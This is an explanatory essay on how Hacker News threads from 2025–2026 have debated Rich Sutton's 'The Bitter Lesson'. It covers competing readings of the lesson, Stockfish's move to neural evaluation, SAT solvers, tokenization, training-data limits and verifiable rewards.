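# How Hacker News Has Received Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

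## Sutton's essay and how Hacker News reads it

*The Bitter Lesson* is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He published it on his website on 13 March 2019. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge, a bitter lesson for the researchers who had supplied that knowledge.

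"The bitter lesson" has become a stock phrase on Hacker News, a website where users, mainly programmers, post links and argue about them. Commenters apply it to chess programs, racing drones and startup strategy, and they often disagree about what it means before they debate whether it is true.

### The argument

Sutton argues that researchers try to build what they know about a problem into their programs. This always helps in the short term, he writes, and is satisfying to do, but the gains later level off and the built-in knowledge can hold back further progress. A rival approach then overtakes theirs by applying large amounts of computation to search and learning. Search means finding a good answer by examining many possibilities, as a chess program examines moves, and learning means adjusting a system automatically from data or experience.

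The falling price of computation drives the sequence. Sutton appeals to a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A researcher on a three-year project sees little of that growth and plans as if computation were constant, which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. That assumption fails soon after the project ends. A method that can use the extra computation keeps improving, while hand-written rules mostly stay as good as their authors made them.

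Sutton concedes that the two approaches need not conflict, but he thinks they usually do. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and they grow attached to the approach they have invested in. He also argues that human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. This last point is the most important because it is the only one that explains how built-in knowledge could harm a method rather than just become redundant.

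He supports this with four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, though learning mattered there as well, because the program learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and more on computation. In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed features such as edges in favour of neural networks that learn their own.

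Sutton makes a small concession when he notes that the networks in his vision example still use convolution, which builds in a human assumption that a useful visual pattern may appear anywhere in an image. He therefore advises building in very little, only general methods that let a system find things out for itself: "We want AI agents that can discover like we can."

Sutton selected his four cases himself, so they are only suggestive evidence for a law of research. He does not look for fields in which hand-built knowledge kept its lead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different objection the same month in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the winning methods had themselves needed a great deal of human ingenuity.

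### What a Hacker News thread can show

Anyone with a Hacker News account can submit a link. The submission starts with one point, and each upvote from another user adds one. The site ranks submissions mainly by points and age, so a link that gets no votes in its first hours usually drops too far down the list for most people to see. Users can also comment on a submission, reply to each other and vote on comments. Only a comment's author can see its score, while everyone else sees just the order that results from the votes.

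Hacker News threads are not a survey of developers, since the comments come only from people who happened to see the link and cared enough to write. An upvote may mean agreement, interest, or a wish to see the article criticized. Most commenters write under handles, and a reader often cannot tell a specialist from a confident amateur. The programmer Dan Luu defends the site in *HN: comments are underrated*, but he still finds that the vast majority of comments on subjects he knows are wrong and that a thread rarely has even one well-informed comment. When there is one, he says, it usually rises to the top of the thread. The quality of a comment's argument therefore matters much more than the number of people who take its side.

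Nearly all the discussion since 2025 has taken place under articles about the essay. The January 2025 thread *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson* (2025) was about startups. In July the user GavCo submitted *"The Bitter Lesson" is wrong. Well sort of*, an article by Assaf Pinhasi. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) followed in August. Its author doubts that adding computation is always practical and cites a chess engine as a counterexample. The thread about it contains much of the best argument about what Sutton meant. In late August commenters discussed the supply of training data in *The Bitter Lesson Is Misunderstood* (2025), and the article's author, kushalc, joined in.

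Two small threads followed in March 2026. In one, wonderwhyer, the developer of a tool that gives AI agents access to a user's files, posted an article applying the lesson to AI products. In the other, slygent posted *The Bitter Lesson Has No Utility Function*, a defence of decision theory. In June someone resubmitted Sutton's essay. The largest thread by far was in December, on Zmiev's *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (2026), which is about the procedures that programmers build around language models.

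| Thread | Date | Points | Comments | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson* | 12 January 2025 | not recorded | 129 | not recorded |
| *"The Bitter Lesson" is wrong. Well sort of* | July 2025 | 27 | not recorded | four hours after posting |
| *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* | 1 August 2025 | 180 | 65 | points six months later, comments at an unrecorded time |
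| *The Bitter Lesson Is Misunderstood* | 28 August 2025 | not recorded | 49 | not recorded |
| wonderwhyer's article on AI products | about 1 March 2026 | 3 | 1 | four hours after posting |
| *The Bitter Lesson Has No Utility Function* | 12 March 2026 | not recorded | 8 | two hours after posting |
| *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton's essay) | June 2026 | 1 | 0 | not recorded |
| *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* | about 2 December 2026 | 448 | 304 | not recorded |

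The counts keep rising while a thread is active, so a figure from the second hour is hardly comparable to one from the sixth month. They also include comments unrelated to Sutton. Several of the eight comments under slygent's submission are about the author's admission that a language model had helped to write it.

The essay got one point in June 2026, meaning that nobody besides the submitter had voted for it, yet six months later an article applying it to programmers' daily work drew 304 comments. Many users already know the seven-year-old essay and have little reason to vote for it, and plenty of good links go unnoticed because they are posted at a bad time, so the low score doesn't show that users had lost interest in Sutton. Some users don't know the essay's argument, though. In the August 2025 thread, bigstrat2003 mentioned never having heard of the bitter lesson before that day.

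The threads discussed here date from 2025 and 2026, when conversations about AI were mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The threads don't show how the site received the essay in 2019.

### Four claims under one name

The most useful comment for sorting out the disagreement came from joe_the_user in the August 2025 thread on the lesson's limits. People repeat the bitter lesson so often, joe_the_user suggested, because they use the phrase for any of four claims:

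1. General-purpose algorithms that scale will beat algorithms that do not.
2. The simplest general-purpose algorithm that scales will win, at least over time.
3. Neural networks will win.
4. LLMs will reach AGI with nothing more than additional resources.

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The complaint is that speakers slide between the claims. Another user, arrowsmith, called this a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the challenger has gone.

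Sutton plainly makes the claim about general algorithms that scale. It nearly paraphrases his opening sentence, if one keeps his qualifier "ultimately".

Sutton only partly supports the claim about simplicity. He describes the winning chess program as simpler than its rivals, and he wants designers to build in as little as possible. But he never ranks general methods by simplicity, and he mentions that the chess program used special hardware and software. A more complicated learning method that made better use of computation would not contradict him.

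Neural networks are Sutton's most recent examples in speech and vision, but he does not present them as the final winners. Learning played little part in the 1997 chess victory, and the statistical speech systems of the 1970s used hidden Markov models, which are not neural networks. Sutton says two broad classes of technique scale without limit, search and learning. Commenters who take the essay to be only about neural networks leave out search, as throw1289312 pointed out in the same thread during an argument over the chess engine Stockfish.

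The claim about LLMs and AGI has no basis in the text, which mentions neither. Sutton's wish for agents that discover things, rather than agents "which contain what we have discovered", could even count against systems that learn mostly from human writing, and he later voiced doubts about LLMs. In the thread, lisper came close to this claim, but feared that AI companies might reach general intelligence by *combining* LLMs with a simple search algorithm.

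Outside Hacker News, Rogers (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a presentation for the machine-learning conference ICLR. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. The soft reading is weaker than anything on joe_the_user's list because it describes the past without making a prediction. Sutton goes further by drawing a rule about what works in the long run from premises he calls historical observations, and a reader can accept the history while doubting the rule.

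### How long is the long run?

Many commenters defend Sutton by extending the period to which the lesson applies. In the same August thread, grubbypaw argued that the lesson is about how to spend an entire career. It assumes Moore's law, and it holds because general methods benefit from hardware gains that specialised methods may miss. Sutton never meant it for comparing two methods on a given day, grubbypaw argued. That comparison is part of the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one already known.

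rhaps0dy had made much the same point a few weeks earlier, in the July thread that GavCo started. Sutton was writing about progress in AI overall, while Pinhasi was writing about building one model for production right now. Some hand-coded knowledge is essential for that second job, rhaps0dy granted, and has still contributed little to progress over the long term. Even convolutional networks seemed to rhaps0dy to be on their way out, and energy123 offered the same history in August: hand-engineered features gave way to convolutional networks, which gave way to vision transformers, a design with fewer built-in assumptions about images. If they are right, the concession in Sutton's vision example was temporary.

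On this reading, a developer can agree with Sutton completely and still hand-code rules for a product that ships next month. That seems correct, and it resolves many arguments on the site in which one person is thinking about the length of a career and the other about a deadline. According to softwaredoug, practitioners stay with proven methods and add human knowledge and rules to make them work, until a fundamental shift forces them to adopt a new way of working, which they then start patching again.

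anp, a self-described outsider to machine learning, asked about the periods between "now" and "my entire career", and whether any given technique for feeding information to an LLM would last. The reading doesn't answer that question, and Sutton doesn't help much because he uses two different timescales. He says that massively more computation arrives over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", which suggests a few years. But in his examples, Go came two decades after chess, and statistical methods took over language processing gradually, over decades. So grubbypaw's career-long version fits Sutton's examples better than it fits his opening paragraph.

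General models may also be overtaking specialised ones faster than before. schmidtleonard told grubbypaw that waiting for a general model to overtake a specialised one had not historically been a winning approach, "Except in the last year or two", and that this exception was why people were citing the lesson so much. hinkley replied that this is how bubbles happen. By October 2026 Zmiev was applying the lesson from one model release to the next, a matter of months. None of Sutton's four cases moved that fast, so they cannot show whether the lesson holds at that speed.

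In the thread on *The Bitter Lesson Is Misunderstood*, an article about LLM developers running short of training text, TheDudeMan took the lesson as advice to choose methods that do not need all that data, and admitted that in many domains nobody knows such methods yet. This reading makes the lesson a guide to what researchers should look for, and today's best systems could fail it. It goes beyond the text, since Sutton writes about computation and counts learning from huge training sets among the successes. The Go example lends it some support, though, because a program that plays against itself uses computation to generate new experience and needs no library of human games.

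### Whether anyone could test it

In the thread on the lesson's limits, xpe, a self-described big fan who had read Sutton's reinforcement learning textbook cover to cover, objected that a lesson that comes true only in the long run is hard to refute. The word "ultimately" sets no date for checking the result, and "most effective" leaves open the measure, which might be performance on some test, the amount of data needed, the ability to adapt to different domains, or energy use. xpe called the lesson "not even wrong", an expression scientists use for claims too vague to be refuted. xpe argued that testing it would require picking a domain and a time, asking whether the general method had won there, and then asking whether the matter was settled or might still change.

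Another exchange in the thread shows the difficulty. PaulHoule pointed out that SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, had improved almost as much since the 1970s as neural networks had. bmc7505 replied that the improvement came mainly from better algorithms running on a single processor, and that nobody had found a uniformly effective way to speed the solvers up with more computation. (yorwba objected that parallel solvers do win in competitions, though probably by less than their extra hardware would suggest.) bmc7505 concluded that either researchers in the field had not yet learned the bitter lesson or the lesson did not apply across all of AI. As long as people can give the first explanation, fifty years of contrary experience in a field cannot count against Sutton's claim.

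itkovian_ thought that critics were attacking something Sutton had not claimed. On this account he compares two classes of approach: general, simple systems that improve with scale *tend* to outperform hand-engineered systems that do not. He says nothing about how quickly this happens, and he does not claim that LLMs are the best general system. itkovian_ guessed that Sutton probably expects a still more general approach to do better. The underlying mechanism, in itkovian_'s view, is that hand engineering makes a system less general and therefore harder to scale.

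xpe was unmoved, and answered that this was itkovian_'s reading and that a person who chooses the word "lesson" over "tendency" may not be holding the idea lightly. Both can quote the essay. Sutton does write that the two approaches "tend to" conflict, and the mechanism that itkovian_ describes is there in so many words. He also writes that built-in knowledge *always* helps at first, that more computation *inevitably* arrives, and that exploiting it is "the only thing that matters in the long run". itkovian_ has the more defensible claim, and got it by toning Sutton down.

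The vagueness is less of a problem for Sutton's own examples than for later uses of the phrase. In chess and Go everyone agreed on what winning meant, and speech recognition has error rates, so those contests had results. The objection is stronger when someone applies the lesson to a field where people dispute the measure of success, or uses it to predict the outcome of a contest that is still going on. A forecaster could answer the objection by naming the task, the measure and a deadline in advance.

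### From essay to slogan

benreesman's grievance in the August thread was about the people who now quote Sutton. When the essay appeared, benreesman recalled, it addressed serious practitioners, challenged an entrenched dogma, and came from someone with no serious financial stake in the outcome. "It needed saying". Since then it had become "a lazy crutch" for people to whom none of this applies. They had turned it into a guarantee that LLMs trained on Nvidia chips by a handful of American companies would outperform every other approach indefinitely. benreesman thought that outcome was not guaranteed and, in August 2025, did not even look likely. thrawa8387336 asked in the same thread how much of the recent enthusiasm came from people who sell computing power, or who can afford to buy a lot of it.

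Neither commenter quoted anyone who had given such a guarantee, so the charge is an impression of how people talk, and the description of 2019 is one person's memory. A seller's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to check which claim the seller is making. The slogan in benreesman's version repeats joe_the_user's claim about LLMs and adds a list of suppliers.

benreesman expected that the winning systems would have "other stuff" in them, and suggested two candidates. One was JEPA, a design in which a network learns to predict an abstract representation of its input instead of the raw input. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique of sampling many possible continuations that Google DeepMind used in its Go programs. The first is a form of learning and the second a form of search. If either displaced the LLMs of 2025, the slogan would be wrong and Sutton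 would have another example.

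## The case for hand-built knowledge

Commenters who doubt the bitter lesson still link to *A Better Lesson*, which Brooks posted a week after Sutton's essay. fdav did so in the August 2025 thread on the lesson's limits, and ripe summarized the argument underneath. According to that summary, machine learning has not really replaced human knowledge with computation, because people now put their work into encoding data, building datasets and choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network trains.

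### Where the human work goes

Brooks starts with the convolutional networks in Sutton's vision example. These networks have a built-in assumption about where objects appear, and he thinks that making a network learn it would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. He uses colour as an example of knowledge that the designers left out. A network trained for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph sign, which no person does, because people know that stop signs are red. Someone could collect and label enough images for a network to learn how real colours relate to camera pixels, but people would then be supplying the knowledge through the labels, and Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" not to count that work. He says the same about ignoring the work of choosing the network's architecture and training regime.

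In the July 2025 thread on Pinhasi's article, aabhay raised the same issue, describing it as the "harsh reality" of paid data curation, which means selecting and correcting the data a model learns from. In August, kazinator thought the need for good data didn't favor either side, since people who write knowledge into a program by hand can also get it wrong.

Curation relies on human knowledge and costs money, but it is less clear that this counts against Sutton, who objects more narrowly to "building in how we think we think". An annotator who marks a stop sign records an answer and needs no theory of how people recognise signs. Solutions that experts write out step by step are harder to reconcile with his argument, since they do show a model how people believe they reason.

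Brooks wants researchers to compare everything each approach requires, including human ingenuity, as well as its carbon emissions. He estimated that a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts and a human brain 20, and he expected the gap to matter more as chips improved more slowly. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on Sutton's essay, also expected a slowdown, but guessed that computation per dollar might still grow by a factor of a million or more over a few decades. If Nielsen is closer to the truth, high power use is a reason to wait for cheaper computation rather than to build in knowledge by hand.

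An early reply under Brooks's post offers a more usable rule than either essay, which is that designers should build in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones. The commenter thought this was difficult and expected that the best systems would always combine some built-in knowledge with brute force. A convolutional network comes close to meeting the rule, unlike the thousands of programmers' opinions that chess engines used to contain, such as how much a well-placed rook is worth.

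### Stockfish and Leela

Even Sutton's first example, Deep Blue, relied on a good deal of chess knowledge. The IBM machine that beat Kasparov examined up to about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts. One feature gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders thought this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid and guesses that a self-taught program would have lost to it at the time.

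The argument on Hacker News is about a later engine, Stockfish, a free program maintained by volunteers. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* uses it as the main counterexample to Sutton. According to the essay, Stockfish's hand-written code for judging positions was holding it back in 2019. Its developers then adopted deep-learning techniques from Leela Chess Zero, a rival that had started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing itself. They trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's, put it inside their conventional program, and "crushed Leela overnight".

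The real sequence was slower. *TCEC15* records that Leela beat Stockfish by 53.5 points to 46.5 in the 2019 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Leela won another final in 2020. Stockfish took the title back the next season, also by 53.5 to 46.5, while people were still writing its evaluation, the part of the program that scores a position. Stockfish added the neural evaluation on 6 August 2020, according to its *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. In the season that began that day, it beat Leela by 54.5 to 45.5, scoring one point more than in its previous win. Its gain over its own older version was much larger, at about 90 Elo rating points, which means the new version would take about 63% of the available points in a match between the two.

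The technique came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, not from Leela. plumthreads recalled the shogi origin, and the developers confirm it. A move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only part of the network, and an ordinary processor can do this fast enough to keep up with a deep search. Leela later supplied training data. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers combined billions of positions that Leela had evaluated with billions that Stockfish had.

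Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, kept the hand-written evaluation as an alternative. The developers froze that code, hoping it would suggest further inputs for the network or improvements to the search. It didn't, and they deleted it in July 2023. Their explanation, which NextChessMove reproduces as *Remove classical evaluation*, describes the old evaluation as probably the best of its class and roughly a quarter of the program's code. Removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo points. By then, Stockfish used the code only to evaluate nearly decided positions quickly. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, used a second, smaller network for this instead, and Stockfish 19 dropped that network in September 2026.

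For evaluation, chess went much as Sutton would have predicted. Hand-built knowledge helped for decades, but within three years of the first network it added almost nothing. People still build some chess knowledge into the program, though, by choosing which features to give the network as inputs. Stockfish 18, also released in 2026, added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 trimmed those and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The network learns how to use these features from training.

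The other half of the program is its search, and throw1289312's point that Sutton names search alongside learning applies here. Stockfish improves with more computation, so it is hardly a clean counterexample. mtlmtlmtlmtl objected that the basic method, alpha-beta search, does not scale all that well. Alpha-beta skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If a typical position offers 35 legal moves, looking one half-move further multiplies the work by 35 without this trick and, at best, by about 6 with it. A thousand times more computation, the increase Sutton's argument implies over twenty years, would then add about four half-moves. Stockfish looks much deeper than that arithmetic suggests because, in mtlmtlmtlmtl's account, its developers have added practically every improvement anyone has thought of, many of them based on knowledge of chess.

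plumthreads replied that getting more out of the hardware is itself a way of increasing computation. jgalt212 called Stockfish a hybrid, as littlestymaar had in the July thread, and this describes the program best. lisper had argued for the same sort of combination in robots thirty-five years earlier, joining a fast reactive controller to a slower one that plans.

Stockfish's development process is a hybrid too. Before a change to its play goes in, volunteers' computers test it in tens of thousands of games against an older version. These tests had used more than 20,900 years of processor time by November 2026. Programmers think of the heuristics, and the test results determine which ones stay. The volunteers' unpaid contribution also weakens a remark by aydyn, who attributed Stockfish's lead to the lack of money in applying large amounts of computation to chess after DeepMind's AlphaZero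 beat Stockfish in 2017. The training set has grown from millions of positions in 2020 to hundreds of billions, all scored by a Leela network. The essay's claim that the developers "utterly rejected scaling laws" is true of the network's size during play but badly wrong about its training.

### Logic solvers and rule engines

PaulHoule took the argument beyond games by comparing SAT solvers with neural networks. Engineers use these logic solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. bmc7505 supported the reply that better algorithms account for most of the progress by citing *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three old solvers and three recent ones on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows the lowest and highest number of problems solved in each group.

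| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, so twenty years of algorithms were worth at least as much as twenty years of hardware. More relevant to Sutton, the better algorithms also made better use of the extra computation. The new computer let the old solvers solve between 3 and 56 more problems, and the new solvers between 82 and 118 more.

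That makes SAT solvers an odd example to use against Sutton. A solver has no built-in knowledge of chips or timetables. It searches, and when a set of guesses leads to a contradiction, a modern solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule against repeating that combination. People needed a lot of ingenuity to invent this, but they put it into a general method, as Sutton recommends. PaulHoule's example is still evidence against the belief that only neural networks improve.

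PaulHoule's second example, rule engines, is closer to hand-built knowledge. These programs apply large collections of if-then rules that people have written. He remembered that 10,000 rules looked unmanageable in the early 1980s, when many systems lacked the Rete algorithm, which saves partial matches so that the engine doesn't have to recheck every rule against every fact. By 2015 an engine called Drools could run a million rules. But writing correct rules was always the hard part, and faster matching doesn't help people do that.

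bmc7505's wider complaint was that solvers make poor use of extra processors. Fichte and colleagues cannot settle it, because they left out parallel solvers, which the old hardware could not run. yorwba answered by pointing to the annual solver competition. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, by Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, reports that the best sequential solver solved 327 of 400 problems with 5,000 seconds for each. The best parallel solver, MallobSat, solved 337 with only 1,000 seconds for each, on 64 threads, as SAtRes reports in *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025).

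The official scores count each unsolved problem as twice the time limit. Without those penalties, MallobSat averaged about 94 seconds per solved problem and the sequential winner about 538, a speed-up of less than six from 64 threads. The comparison is rough, because the two programs differ, ran on different machines and did not solve exactly the same problems. It still fits yorwba's guess that the gain is real but far from proportional. bmc7505 replied that 64 is a tiny number beside the 14,592 cores of a single Nvidia H100, the kind of chip on which companies train language models. MallobSat has competed on 1,600 threads in other years, still far fewer than a data centre can run.

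### Bearings, trailers and small datasets

Several commenters had watched colleagues prefer a neural network to a method that already worked. bsoles described people feeding deep networks raw vibration readings, taken at rates like 40,000 a second, to find faults in bearings. A Fourier transform, which shows how strong a signal is at each frequency, makes these faults much easier to see, because a damaged bearing knocks at regular intervals.

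A network could learn the transform, but for one second of that signal, a fully connected layer would need 40,000 × 40,000 weights, or 1.6 billion, to represent a calculation that engineers can already write down exactly. The transform is also very general, with uses from radio to medical scanners, and it assumes only that bearing faults repeat. It passes the test from the reply to Brooks because it doesn't rule out any solution the network might have found. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind making a similar point, that the lesson applies more where knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically".

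jvanderbot's story is about a parked semi-trailer. The team used deep learning from end to end to estimate which way the trailer was facing, and the answer was consistently wrong by 30 degrees. jvanderbot proposed going back to traditional state estimation, which combines measurements with an explicit model of the object, and came away feeling like "the jerk". physicsguy, who works on vibration monitoring, said that customers of a competitor that relied heavily on machine learning kept getting false alarms with no explanation. In the July thread, roadside_picnic brought up small datasets, where there may be too few examples for a network to learn what an engineer already knows.

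These are anecdotes, and nobody in the thread could check whether a better-trained network would have got the trailer right. The usual answer, which energy123 stated as a rule, is that built-in assumptions become less useful over time. That argument is weaker here than in chess, because a chess program can generate as many games as its computing power allows, whereas someone has to record real bearings as they fail. Cheaper processors do not produce more failures to record. Built-in assumptions could still become less useful if a model trained on many kinds of machine needed only a few examples of a new one.

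Simulation is another way around the shortage. sorenjan cited a racing drone that beat the best human pilots using a network of about 200 parameters, trained on both simulated and real flight data. sorenjan said the network needed less computation than some classical controllers and won because it was more general. logicchains described the same approach in finance, where a small network learns option prices from a vast number of simulations. In both cases learning replaced a hand-designed procedure, but someone had to write the simulator, and its equations are human knowledge. ssivark added that the drone probably flew a course fixed in advance, with no unexpected obstacles.

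### How a language model's text gets cut up

LLMs also have hand-built parts. Before training, developers divide text into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and the model receives each token as a single unit rather than as individual letters or digits. In a June 2025 Hacker News thread on tokenization, one commenter explained how this affects arithmetic. By default, a tokenizer may split 1234567 from the left, as 123 456 7. Splitting from the right, as 1 234 567, always puts the hundreds, tens and units in the last group, and models then do much better at sums.

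Somebody asked whether such cleverness was the opposite of the bitter lesson. The first commenter supposed that it was, and said that many people would love to get rid of tokenization and learn from more data. One newer design, BLT, decides where to cut text by how predictable the next piece is, but numbers might still cause trouble. When a program reads 123 from left to right, the 1 could stand for hundreds or millions, depending on how many digits follow. The commenter suggested another human trick, writing numbers backwards.

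Another commenter thought the objection was misplaced because Sutton opposes programming human knowledge into a system, not clever architectures. But digit grouping does program in human knowledge, since it encodes how people write numbers. Someone else pointed out that tokenization had already been through one bitter lesson, when simple statistics about which letters occur together replaced word-splitting rules written by grammar experts. Tokenization therefore looks like convolution did in 2019, as a modest hand-built part that helps now but that many researchers expect to be replaced. Other commenters would avoid the problem by having the model call a calculator, which nobody proposes to replace with learning.

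### Does decision theory count as hand-built knowledge?

In March 2026, slygent's thread *The Bitter Lesson Has No Utility Function* raised the question of what counts as hand-built knowledge. slygent had argued in an earlier essay that mainstream AI quietly abandoned decision theory because deep learning "absorbed all the oxygen", and a Hacker News commenter attributed this argument to annoyance at the bitter lesson. According to passages quoted in *Reflections on AI's Bitter Lesson and the Decline of Decision Theory*, slygent had never read Sutton, and after reading him concluded that the commenter had miscategorized decision theory, which belonged neither with hand-built knowledge nor with the methods that beat it.

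Decision theory is the study of how to choose under uncertainty. In its standard form, an agent scores each action by multiplying the value, or utility, of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. The probabilities don't have to come from a person.

PaulHoule, who had spent much of the 2010s going back over symbolic AI, agreed with slygent that decision theory was important but thought slygent was "defending a boundary that isn't there". In PaulHoule's view, symbolic systems' worst problem had been reasoning with uncertainty, and decision theory connects computation to action whether the computation uses rules or learning. One of PaulHoule's examples was a set of address-matching rules that might be 99.9% reliable in some cases and 97% in others. If a correct automatic match saves one dollar and a wrong one costs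 fifty, each match gains about 95 cents on average at 99.9% and loses about 53 cents at 97%. The calculation is the same if a neural network produced the percentages.

slygent does seem right that decision theory is not hand-built knowledge in Sutton's sense, because it contains no facts about addresses or anything else. The one dollar and the fifty do have to come from somewhere, and Sutton's essay is about how to reach a goal, not about how to choose one. But PaulHoule's example also suggests that there was never much of a contest between decision theory and learning, since a learned model can supply one of the inputs the formula needs.

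ordu was more interested in who would get the money. The bitter lesson may have no utility function, ordu wrote, but it has predictive power: decision theory, Bayesian networks and causal methods will find niche uses while LLMs take the funding. This will last until LLMs reach a local maximum, a point from which more resources bring no real improvement. Then the market will crash, and a lot of clever unemployed people will look for something to combine with LLMs, which will be the older methods' big chance. ordu set no date for any of this, so the forecast is as hard to refute as xpe found Sutton's.

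## Whether scaling leads to AGI

ordu expected language models to reach a point where more resources bring no real improvement. Seven months earlier, in the thread on *The Bitter Lesson Is Misunderstood*, cs702 had argued that they were already getting there. The boldest claim people make under Sutton's name is that LLMs will reach AGI with nothing but additional resources, and in cs702's argument one of those resources, training text, is running out.

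### Computation, parameters and text

The argument depends on the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D is the number of tokens of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations.

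cs702 combined this with scaling laws, measured formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. They suggest that a developer gets the most out of a budget by increasing parameters and text together. Twice the computation then pays for about 1.41 times as many of each, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. The model in the example would grow to 1.41 trillion parameters and need 14.1 trillion tokens. With a hundred times the computation it would need 100 trillion.

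cs702 believed that developers had already used all the text there was. They would have to find new architectures with different scaling laws, or generate synthetic data, training material that a computer produces, which cs702 compared to dreams.

The formula doesn't support cs702's statement that nobody can add computation without adding data, because it only counts operations. Doubling the parameters while keeping the same text also doubles C, and so does training on the same text twice. Scaling laws predict smaller gains from adding computation in these ways, but they don't predict that the gains will stop. C also excludes computation used after pre-training, the first stage of training, such as when a model practices on problems or works at length on a single answer.

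The supply of text was also larger than cs702 assumed. The research group Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032, according to a 2026 article in The Next Web on Sutton's objections to synthetic data. At the example's ten tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model of 30 trillion parameters and take 900 times the example's computation. That is fewer than ten doublings, and the stock includes plenty of text that nobody would want to train on, so cs702 was right about the limit but expected it too soon.

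Commenters suggested sources of more training data. dr_dshiv noted that only about a tenth of the Latin printed between 1400 and 1800 is digitized, but jacobolus replied that far more English has been written in the past few years than Latin in all of history. visarga, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, preferred chat logs, which show what people want and where the models go wrong. By visarga's figures, these logs grow by more than a trillion tokens a day, so a year of them would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of the whole stock. The models themselves write much of that text, though.

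geetee asked why a model that had read every book and newspaper should need a "second internet" at all. brazzy answered that current methods cannot get any more intelligence out of the text that exists, which makes the shortage partly a fault of the methods. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, a dissertation on computer vision, argues that better-designed networks can manage with less data and less computation. Small image models are a long way from AGI, but they do suggest that the amount of text a model needs is not fixed.

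More text of the same kind would not have helped FloorEgg, who was automating work for customers whose past documents were full of reasoning errors. FloorEgg said that training on them was "like trying to converge on noise", and instead built a system that let people explain what they wanted done. According to FloorEgg, customers who compared its output with their old records usually found that the mistakes were in the records. FloorEgg was selling the system and had an interest in saying so, but models that learn by imitation generally face this problem.

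### Answers a machine can check

charleshn called the shortage "a non issue" and cited AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. jeremyjh objected that chess has bounded rules and a measurable winner. "How do you achieve this for a language model?"

charleshn's answer was verifiable rewards. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. The model writes several attempts, the program marks each one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. charleshn's example was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a Chinese AI company that applied this kind of reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model.

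cs702 replied that this was synthetic data, which the original comment had already listed as a way out, and that is fair. The two mostly agreed about what developers should do and disagreed about whether to call the situation a limit. kushalc, the article's author, didn't think scaling was dead either, and said that anyone able to produce verifiable rewards for some part of the world could generate essentially unlimited data about it.

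It remains unclear how much of the world that covers. charleshn thought the method worked very well for mathematics and algorithms, but conceded that fields where answers are hard to verify, such as theoretical physics, were "another story". scotty79 proposed turning language into a game in which models set each other puzzles and judge each other's arguments, and accepted that some of the results would resemble the ramblings of pre-scientific philosophers. But models that share a mistake will reward each other for making it, whereas the rules of chess determine the winner regardless of what the players believe. jeremyjh's objection therefore still matters for AGI, which by definition has to handle work that no program can check.

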